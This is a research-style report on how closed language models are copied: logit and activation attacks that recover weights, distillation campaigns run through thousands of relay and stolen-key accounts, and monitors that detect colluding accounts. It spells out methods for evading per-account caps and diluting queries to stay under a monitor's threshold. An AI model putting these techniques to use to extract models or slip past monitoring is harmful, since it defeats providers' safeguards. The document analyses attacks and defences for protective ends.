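After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, and Google also changed its API. This made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues had a version that needed only the identity of the chosen token, though it took about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. They also considered limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt, but an attacker could get around that with multiple accounts unless the company pooled all its users' queries. But Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning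 Systems* that when a filter compares queries across users, an attacker can use its refusals to find out what other people asked.

By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models, according to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. A later result suggests that hiding log-probabilities isn't enough if users can still set logit biases. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so in exact arithmetic nobody can learn that constant from them. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding reveals it. The size of the rounding error depends on the size of the logit, and with a well-chosen bias, differences in rounding error can change which token has the highest logit.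 If the attacker knows roughly what range the logits fall in, at most 52 queries recover two original logits exactly, and one of them is enough to determine the constant. Chen and Gong used this method to recover the whole output matrix of one small model, up to the usual change of coordinates, and showed that subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias can prevent the leak.

How much harm this does is debatable. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, since users can detect when a provider quietly changes its model, while a competitor can't use the width to build a better model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences. They were more concerned that anyone could extract precise weights from a deployed model at all, and that later attacks might extract more.

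### What activations add

Logits expose only the output of the last layer, whereas activations can expose both the input and the output of a layer, which makes its weights much easier to recover.

Much of a transformer consists of linear maps, which multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. If the input has *d* numbers, *d* pairs of inputs and outputs determine the map completely, provided the inputs are linearly independent. Suppose a map turns (1, 0) into (3, 1) and (0, 1) into (2, 5). Then it must turn (4, 2) into 4 × (3, 1) + 2 × (2, 5) = (16, 14), and every other output can be calculated the same way. Two researchers who don't know each other could each have recorded one of the pairs. If the map also adds a constant, the group needs one more pair, as in Tramèr and colleagues' example.

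Here both sides of each pair are in the model's own coordinates, so no unknown change of coordinates remains. Two kinds of access can therefore reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose one researcher may see logits and another may see the final activations that *W* multiplies. The first can recover *W* only up to an unknown change of coordinates, and the second can't recover it at all. If they ran the same 4,096 suitable prompts and shared the results, they could solve for *W* exactly, apart from rounding. Separate caps on logits and activations would not detect that the results had been combined.

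The effect of a cap also depends on whether it counts queries or input-output pairs. A model computes activations for every token in a text, so one query with a 1,000-token text can return 1,000 pairs. If a researcher is allowed to see the inputs and outputs of a linear map 4,096 numbers wide, five such queries could supply enough pairs to determine it. A single account could then determine the map within a limit of 500 queries, while a limit of 500 pairs would hold until nine accounts combined their results.

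A company can avoid this by releasing only the activations between whole layers, which are all that many studies need. A whole layer is not a linear map, so collecting *d* pairs does not give its weights. The company could also transform each account's answers differently, because the algebra requires everyone's answers to be in the same coordinates.

### Where exact recovery gets hard

Between its linear maps, a transformer applies functions that bend, clip or rescale the numbers. The simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A zero doesn't show how negative the input was, so an attacker trying to recover the weights has to find inputs that switch the unit on. Some units almost never switch. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that when attackers see only a network's final label, finding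 inputs that switch such units becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They proposed a partial workaround that uses deeper layers to recover the missing weights.

Researchers have had methods for fully copying small ReLU networks for years, but Carlini and colleagues listed several reasons why those methods don't carry over to commercial language models. The models take tokens as input, and an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount. They also use activation functions other than ReLU, contain components such as attention (which lets each token draw on earlier ones), return outputs with limited precision and are far larger. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their own attack beyond one layer.

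Access to internals would weaken some of these obstacles. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) assumes an attacker who can feed any numbers into one feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and read the output. The blocks studied use smooth functions, which have no switch to look for, so the attacker measures how the output curves as the input changes slightly. That curvature depends on the directions of the hidden weights. In tests on small image-recognition transformers, 8,193 queries recovered these directions with an average alignment of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the function (1 would be a perfect match). Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the block's remaining weights and put the copy in place of the original block. The classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92 per cent of images.

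These blocks were only 64 numbers wide. Testing each point takes 2*d*² + 1 queries, where *d* is the block's width, so a block 4,096 numbers wide would need more than 33 million. The attacker must also be able to set the block's input freely. A programme that only reports activations for submitted text doesn't allow this, but one that lets researchers alter activations, as Charnock and colleagues' white-box level does, comes much closer to allowing it.

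In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover the weights of a single attention head of width *d* with a number of queries that grows as *d*², even though each answer is only one number. If the head has a smaller inner width *r*, the number grows only as *r* × *d*. They also proved that when a model uses many heads side by side, as real models do, different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. An attacker then can't tell from outputs alone which weights the model uses, no matter how many accounts they have. This might not matter much to a thief, since any weights that behave identically would do.

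Noise and rounding give limited protection. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width from LLaMA 7B with the same number of queries whether its weights were stored at 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit precision. Adding noise to the logits made their copy of *W* less accurate, but it also makes the logits less useful. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding and noise substantially reduced recovery, but the average alignment rose back above 0.9 when the attacker took larger steps between inputs. Defences designed specifically to prevent this kind of parameter recovery may not last either. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on one that its designers had called the first.

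A group with more pairs than it needs can also reduce the noise by finding the matrix that best fits them all. Consistent noise would not prevent this, because the extra pairs come from different prompts.

Partial outputs can hide a model's width, but only if they contain fewer logits than the width. If the width is 4,096, seeing 5,000 logits per prompt reveals it just as well as seeing all 100,000. If everyone sees the same 1,000 logits, however, the rank cannot exceed 1,000, which shows only that the width is at least 1,000. That protection disappears if researchers can choose which logits to see, since five accounts could each request a different 1,000 for the same prompts and combine them.

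Narrowing down the unknown change of coordinates that disguises *W* takes many more outputs. Most language models rescale their final activations to a fixed overall size just before multiplying by *W*. The activations then lie on a sphere, which *W* stretches into an ellipsoid that contains all the logits. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation unknown, but it takes about *d*²/2 full outputs instead of *d*. At the API prices of September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cost more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The calculation is also slow, because its running time grows with the sixth power of the width. They extrapolated from small cases that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they could not rule out a faster method.

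| What the group recovers, for *d* = 4,096 | Answers needed | Accounts with 500 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width, and *W* up to an unknown linear change | just over 4,096 full logit vectors | 9 |
| A linear map whose inputs and outputs are both visible | 4,096 pairs | 9 |
| *W* up to a rotation | 8,394,752 full logit vectors | 16,790 |
| Weight directions in one feed-forward block, by Hasan and Vassilev's formula | at least 33,554,433 chosen inputs | at least 67,109 |

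A programme with a few hundred vetted researchers could hardly contain 16,790 colluding accounts, but it could well contain nine, and those might all belong to one laboratory.

### Copying what a model can do

Distillation avoids most of these difficulties because the copier trains a new model to give similar answers instead of trying to recover the original weights. The new model may have a different width, vocabulary and design. As *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the copier can use either output text or logits. Logits give the copier more information per answer because they also cover the tokens that the original model did not choose.

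Researchers who study model theft distinguish accuracy, which means doing as well as the original on some set of tasks, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers on all inputs. Distillation usually aims at accuracy. It has no threshold like *d*, below which the data are nearly useless and above which they reveal everything. The number of answers needed depends on how much of the original's ability the copier wants. More answers generally make a better copy, so pooling helps by supplying more training data. The account networks of 2026 were mostly used for distillation, since they collected chat replies and not internals.

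A model's answers on one topic may also reveal how it would answer on another. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged logits in a large table, with a row for each prompt and columns for many possible continuations. In the open models they tested, the table was close to low rank, although the output layer's design doesn't force this for long continuations. They could therefore approximate one prompt's row as a mix of other rows. With OLMo-1b, they produced coherent continuations of a target prompt while querying the model only on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. The match was approximate, and the method required logits, which most chat users don't get. But they note that the technique could get around filters that look for forbidden prompts. Splitting the nonsensical prompts among several accounts would give a reviewer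 even less to notice in each account.

The 500-vector cap therefore limits the collection of training data much better than it protects the width and *W*. Nine colluding researchers would have 4,500 vectors, enough to find the width and a disguised copy of *W*. But 4,500 next-token predictions are very little training data for a language model, about as many as a model makes while processing ten pages of text.

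## Account networks documented in 2026

Training one model on another's replies takes far more replies than an ordinary account can collect. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government described how Chinese AI companies had allegedly got round this limit by spreading their requests over thousands of accounts. The cases involve chat products, coding tools and commercial APIs, and none of the disclosures describes anyone obtaining activations, gradients or weights. The disclosures are still the best available record of what happens to per-account limits when one party can get almost as many accounts as it wants.

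### The campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average is a little under 700 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its average must have been well over 3,000.

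Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used relays, services that forward their customers' requests to another company's model through accounts the relays control. One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them, within hours according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

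Other American companies reported similar activity that month. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from. Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. In April, a White House memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

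Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had found. A letter of 10 June, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives a total of over 151 million between May and July. If the June figure was complete, more than 120 million of those exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, at over 2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its daily volume after Anthropic found it, or Anthropic at first missed much of the traffic. Both possibilities are discouraging for a company that hopes to enforce its limits by banning accounts.

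Alibaba worked mainly through two pools of accounts, according to Anthropic. The operators set up the first pool, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. They connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi.

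When customers sent questions to Moonshot's Kimi models, Moonshot passed some of them to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's replies, and kept at least some of those replies for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

On 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and describes the aim as extracting reasoning that the company hides from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts fitting the same pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious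 users.

### How hard each account worked

The operators used their accounts at very different rates. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Moonshot's relay averaged about 5.6 exchanges per account per day, based on 300,000 exchanges from 5,380 accounts over 10 days.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or prompts | Days | Average per account per day |
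|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Pattern found by OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |

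The averages are rough. The figure for Zhipu, a developer known outside China as Z.ai, assumes that its 273 accounts carried all the exchanges that Anthropic counted in one of its data pipelines. The multi-day averages assume that every account was active throughout. If the operators replaced accounts during the period, fewer were in use on any given day, and each of those handled more exchanges per day than the table shows. Moonshot's accounts may also have carried other customers' requests.

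Even so, a daily cap on requests per account would have restricted Alibaba far more than Moonshot. With a cap of 200, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts could have made at most 700,000 requests on the peak day, less than a quarter of the actual number. A Moonshot account making 5.6 requests a day would have used less than 3 per cent of its allowance. To slow the relay, Anthropic would have needed a cap of about five requests a day. A single task in a coding tool can exceed that, because such tools send the model a new request after almost every step.

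Monitoring for heavy use also misses accounts that make few requests. The US security agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large business. These checks might well have exposed Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but an account that makes six requests a day looks like an occasional user. The relay's requests also came from real customers with their own questions, so their content would have looked more natural than thousands of variations on one prompt.

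A daily cap of 200 requests per account would not have held Alibaba back for long either. With 20,000 accounts, the size of a relay Anthropic had already found in February, it would have needed only 150 requests from each to reach 3 million a day. The cap makes a campaign more expensive by requiring more accounts, but it doesn't limit how much the campaign can collect in total.

A total budget per account would have done little more against the relay. At 5.6 requests a day, an account takes about three months to use up a budget of 500, and by then its operator may have replaced it with a new account that has its own budget of 500.

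The published cases probably overstate how heavily such accounts are usually used, because heavy use is easier to detect. A network whose accounts each made two or three ordinary-looking requests a day might not appear in these disclosures.

### Where the accounts come from

The most detailed description of the market is in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to sanction relay operators. In China these relays are called "transfer stations", and starting one takes little technical skill. Free programs such as One-API and New-API manage a stock of API keys, the secret codes that let software query a model, and divide requests among them. Operators rent servers, often in Hong Kong or Singapore, to hide where the requests come from. They sell access on shopping sites such as Taobao and Xianyu, where the leading reseller of Claude access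 has made over 50,000 sales.

Most of this trade may not involve distillation. The customers include Chinese developers and researchers who want help with code or translation and can't buy access directly. Their demand keeps the relays in business, and their requests make it harder to detect anyone collecting training data.

Operators also budget for bans. CloseAI, a large relay that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among its clients, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. If an account costs $5 to set up and makes 500 requests before the model's developer bans it, replacing it adds one cent to the cost of each request, which the relay can pass on to its customers.

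According to Anthropic, relays open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Per-account limits are a weak defense against stolen keys, because each key belongs to a real customer with a genuine history and possibly a high usage limit. In a separate extortion case, attackers used one victim's key for about three weeks. CNAS describes a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in December 2024 against the operators of a service that resold stolen keys to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

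Many people can also share one account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. Anthropic found a relay account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An account limit is therefore a poor measure of what one person obtains, since a single party may hold thousands of accounts or share one with many others.

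Several companies may also offer the same model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share the user's inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give software access to many models through one connection, can send requests under their own credentials, which hides the user's identity. CNAS gives the example of a campaign that queries GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. If each company set its own cap, the campaign would have three allowances, and each company would see only part of the traffic unless they shared information.

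Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, avoided the need for accounts by buying records of Claude conversations from data vendors and training on them. Third-party applications and routing services had saved their users' conversations and sold them. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax used a shell company with no visible connection to itself to set up a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded that the relay's purpose was to collect conversations for training.

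The result resembles collusion, except that the people whose answers are pooled may not know about it. Each may have stayed within every limit, and a cap on SenseTime's own accounts would not have limited what it could buy.

### What the US agencies added

The joint advisory issued in September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI covers campaigns against several American developers, while Anthropic and OpenAI reported mainly on campaigns against their own models. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

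The agencies write that the companies deliberately divided their requests among providers and platforms so that no single one could detect the whole operation. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' systems could automatically switch to another. Alibaba's second pool of accounts served the same purpose within one provider's service. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists fraudulent accounts and single accounts used across many addresses among the methods in the advisory.

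The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The Next Web points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the distillation.

### Replies and doubts

The Next Web reports that Liu Chang, a spokesman for China's embassy, rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not immediately responded in June either.

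Much of the public argument has been about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot in July of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers outside the dispute pointed to the lack of evidence, and some drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

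The September publications only partly answer them. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. But Anthropic describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, a different line, and reports that the vast majority of requests in Moonshot's ten-day relay went to Opus. Anthropic mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, but the only attempt on Fable it describes in detail is one that Zhipu gave up.

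Some dates in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1. This may be careless drafting, since DeepSeek kept updating its models, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

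OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this and declined to say more "for security reasons". OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 suspicious users may not have been one network.

Anthropic explained more of its reasoning in February, when it wrote that it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, and that other companies had seen some of the same operators. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it because the logs are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies, and it argued in the same statement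 that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's copyrighted work, and that distillation is common in legitimate research.

Per-account limits fail if the accounts in a network were working together, regardless of whether Moonshot or someone else ran the network or how much Kimi K3 depended on Claude. The evidence that accounts worked together is stronger where the operators shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, as Anthropic reports for DeepSeek, or moved to new accounts straight after a ban, as it reports for Alibaba. The number of exchanges attributed to each company is less certain because several companies used some of the same relay accounts.

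### What carries over to a small vetted programme

Nobody could open 5,380 accounts with disposable email addresses in a programme that gives 200 vetted researchers access to a model's internals. Even 20 false researchers would take up a tenth of the places, and replacing one after a ban would mean getting another person through the application process.

Restricted access may also keep such networks away. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. But the companies may have had easier targets. When Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's staff, they switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Someone who wanted a closed model's activations would have few alternatives to a research programme that offered them, and so more reason to persist.

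An attacker in such a programme could also need very little access. Five long queries might be enough to determine one of the model's linear maps if the map's inputs and outputs are visible. The average account in Moonshot's relay made more than five requests a day, but that would have been too few to trigger a volume monitor.

Reserve accounts would work on a small scale too. A laboratory with three approved accounts could do all its collecting through one and switch to the others if the company suspended it. To prevent this, the company would have to recognise that the three accounts belong to one group, which should be easier when it knows each researcher's employer, but not if the group spans several institutions.

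Vetting applicants wouldn't protect the programme from stolen credentials, because a thief with a researcher's key also has her approved status and whatever remains of her budget. Fraudsters already use research status to get ordinary commercial access. In February Anthropic listed educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened its checks on all three.

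The trade in saved conversations could also have an equivalent among researchers, who often use shared software to run experiments and store the results. If several teams sent their queries through a service hosted by someone else, the host could keep a copy of every activation returned. The host would then have all the teams' results without holding an account in the programme, and without any researcher having agreed to share.

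## Detecting accounts that work together

Per-account limits would hold if a company could tell which accounts work together, because it could then count their queries as coming from one party. Identifying these accounts is called linkage. Companies usually start with metadata, which records who paid, which network and device they used, and when. If metadata doesn't reveal the link, companies can examine the queries themselves, but these are much harder to interpret.

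### Payment, network, device and timing

Two accounts that pay with the same card very likely have the same owner, and two that log in from the same machine probably do. A reviewer can also follow links from account to account. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a laptop with C, all three are worth reviewing, even though A and C share neither. Timing adds evidence because software that controls many accounts tends to start and stop them together, or to switch one on when another stops working.

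Anthropic found shared payments and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts, which suggested that a program was dividing one stream of work among them. In another case, Anthropic traced the logins of a newly opened relay account to proxies that a banned group of accounts had used. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of suspicious accounts, so that it can act against all of them instead of banning them one by one.

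An operator with money can remove most of these links by using virtual payment cards and residential proxies, both of which Alibaba's first pool of accounts used. Links also go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that resold model access to life scientists. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

Metadata can also link people who aren't working together. Everyone at a university may reach the internet through a few shared IP addresses, and a department may pay for all its researchers with one card. In a research programme, these links would be common, and most would not indicate collusion.

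Metadata is also much more useful for detecting Sybil accounts than for detecting collusion. One person with five accounts has to pay for and operate them all, which tends to leave traces. Five real researchers who collude each have their own card, laptop and working hours, and they pool their answers on a shared drive that the company never sees.

### Detectors that read the queries

Older detectors look at one account at a time. *PRADA* (2018) describes one that measures how far each new query is from the same client's earlier ones and raises an alarm when those distances stop following the bell curve its designers expect from ordinary use. Another, SEAT, also looks for suspicious patterns in a client's queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) rates both as good at catching large numbers of structured queries but notes that they may fail against attackers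 who imitate ordinary use.

These detectors also need many queries from each account. In *FDINet*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested PRADA on six extraction attacks against image classifiers. With batches of 50 queries, it detected none of the attacks. With batches of 500, it flagged nearly all the batches from two attacks and a minority of those from the other four, but on one dataset it also flagged 36 per cent of harmless batches. An attacker who splits 500 queries evenly across ten accounts leaves such a detector with only 50 queries per account.

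Yao and colleagues' detector, FDINet, compares accounts in pairs. It runs each submitted image through the protected model and measures how far the resulting internal features are from those of typical training images. Queries from the same attack method tend to deviate in similar ways, so FDINet treats two accounts as colluding if a standard statistical test shows no significant difference between their deviations. In a simulation with 100 accounts, of which 2 to 20 were colluding, it identified colluders with over 91 per cent accuracy.

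The simulated clients sent 50,000 queries each. An account in Moonshot's relay, at 5.6 exchanges a day, would need about 24 years to send that many. The test is also less reliable with few queries, because a small sample often shows no significant difference between clients who differ, and FDINet classifies that as collusion. The number of account pairs to compare grows quickly, to about 5 billion for 100,000 accounts.

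Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, analysed the combined stream of queries without separating it by account. They took 1,500 queries at a time, converted each to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the batch differed from past harmless traffic. The detector caught 93.7 per cent of batches in which a tenth of the queries came from an attack, and 59 per cent of those in which a twentieth did. It raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of harmless batches. A version of PRADA adapted to the same task caught 25.4 per cent at the one-tenth level, with false alarms on 7.3 per cent of batches.

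In these tests, the harmless batches came from the same fixed datasets used to set the detector's threshold, but real traffic changes from week to week. When Khilar (2026) applied the method to real chat logs in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, the detector flagged 11.6 per cent of harmless weekly samples, although the threshold was meant to allow 1 per cent. Testing the whole stream also doesn't identify which accounts the company should investigate.

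### How Khilar's monitor works

Khilar, an independent researcher, assumes that a company cannot link accounts at all and asks what it can still learn from their queries. Each week, a monitor looks for a group of accounts whose queries are unusual when taken together, even though each account may look ordinary alone.

It starts with a fingerprint for each account. An embedding model turns every query into a list of numbers, φ(x), so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of several hundred random settings ω, the monitor then adds up

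ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x))

over all the account's queries. Each term is an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on what the query is about. Arrows for similar queries point roughly the same way and add up, while arrows for unrelated queries mostly cancel. Thirty near-identical queries give a sum almost 30 long, and thirty scattered ones typically give about √30, or 5.5.

Next the monitor compares the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks. It subtracts what the same number of average queries would have given and rescales the result by how much such sums normally vary. An account that asks about an always popular topic therefore doesn't stand out. The resulting list of numbers describes how far and in which direction the account deviates from recent traffic.

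The monitor then builds a table with a row and a column for every account. Each entry is the product of two accounts' deviations, so it is large when both deviate in the same way and near zero when the deviations are unrelated. The table's leading eigenvector weights each account by how much it contributes to the strongest pattern. The monitor treats the smallest set of accounts that together hold half the weight as the suspect group.

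Suppose a student asks only about chemistry homework and has the deviation (10, 0), while two colluders each have (0, 8). The table is

| | Student | Colluder 1 | Colluder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Colluder 1 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Colluder 2 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

The colluders' shared pattern has a strength of 64 + 64 = 128, more than the student's 100, so the monitor picks the colluders. If half of each colluder's queries are ordinary, their deviations shrink to (0, 4) and the strength of their shared pattern falls to 16 + 16 = 32, so the monitor picks the student instead.

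The diagonal entries cause the problem because each is an account's deviation multiplied by itself, which is large for any account with a strong personal interest. Khilar's remedy, "hollowing", deletes the diagonal, scales every account's deviation to the same length, and removes any drift that all accounts share that week. In the example (ignoring drift), only the two entries that pair the colluders are now nonzero. Both are 1, whether or not the colluders have diluted their queries, because dilution shrinks a deviation without changing its direction.

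Finally, the monitor scores the suspect group. The score is high if the group's queries concentrate on a broad topic but are not near-copies of each other. Queries from ordinary groups often are near-copies. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99 per cent of the scores from past weeks. Khilar found that these have to be whole, real weeks. Shuffling accounts or queries to simulate harmless traffic, the textbook shortcut, destroys the coordination among ordinary users that the monitor has to tolerate. Thresholds set once using early weeks also failed, with false alarms on 12 per cent of later harmless samples.

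### The most coordinated ordinary users

Some group of accounts will always look the most suspicious, even in a week without a campaign. Hundreds of students may send in the same problem before a deadline, and a business may run the same script from several accounts. Khilar's central idea is that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users. This threshold, the "benign-coordination barrier", depends only on harmless traffic, so an AI company can measure it without ever having seen an attack.

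If some ordinary groups behave exactly like the campaign, the limit on false alarms also limits how often any monitor can catch the campaign. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of harmless weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in a share α of them. The chance of catching the campaign is then at most α/π. With π = 10 per cent and α = 1 per cent, ten in every hundred harmless weeks contain a lookalike group, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in only one of them. It can therefore flag at most a tenth of lookalike groups, and it can't flag the campaign more often because it can't tell the two apart. The bound limits detection unless lookalikes are as rare as the false alarms the company accepts.

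This is a problem for a programme of interpretability researchers, because colleagues in one laboratory run the same sentences through the same layers, and different laboratories use the same public test sets. Honest groups that look like colluding ones might appear nearly every week, and then even a perfect monitor would detect collusion at a rate little higher than α.

A campaign that differs from ordinary traffic only slightly isn't safe for ever, since the evidence builds up week by week. Khilar works out how much an attacker can collect before it does. If a share *p* of ordinary queries are useful to the attacker anyway, then over *n* queries the attacker can add about

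√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

useful ones beyond the *pn* that ordinary users would have sent. In the chat logs, 1.48 per cent of queries were about the kind of mathematics that the simulated attacker wanted. At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, *n* is 19,680, and with α = 1 per cent the formula gives about 51 extra queries on top of an ordinary 291. Because of the square root, doubling the extra amount takes four times as long.

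The formula assumes an ideal monitor that already has a list of the accounts to watch. Real monitors have no such list, so attackers can do better in practice. The result also depends heavily on *p*. If half of ordinary queries were useful to a copier, as they might well be in a programme that gives out activations, the attackers would get 9,840 useful answers over the same twelve weeks by behaving like everyone else, and about 213 more by departing from that behaviour.

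### Results on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A design will look too good on the weeks it was tuned on, so Khilar then fixed every choice, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. That run used the 31 weeks before them only as history.

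The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that each sent as many queries as a typical user that week. These accounts replaced 50 real ones in samples of up to 252 accounts. In the plain campaign, all the queries came from a set of machine-generated mathematics problems. In the diluted campaign, half of the queries were real users' prompts. The least detectable campaign used only real users' prompts but chose half of them from mathematics. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm on a sample with the campaign but not on the same sample without it.

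| Version of the monitor | False alarms, share of harmless weekly samples | Plain campaign detected | Diluted campaign detected | Least detectable campaign detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with diagonal kept | 1.8% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Hollowed table | 1.9% | 100% | 57% | 4% |
| Hollowed table, up to 20 groups scored | 1.9% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

Hollowing clearly matters. The hollowed version detected 50 to 57 per cent of diluted campaigns across repeated runs. This rose to 89 per cent with another embedding model and 96 per cent when Khilar tested whole weekly populations instead of samples. Scoring up to 20 groups instead of one worked less well on diluted campaigns, because the most suspicious harmless group scores higher when there are more groups, which raises the threshold.

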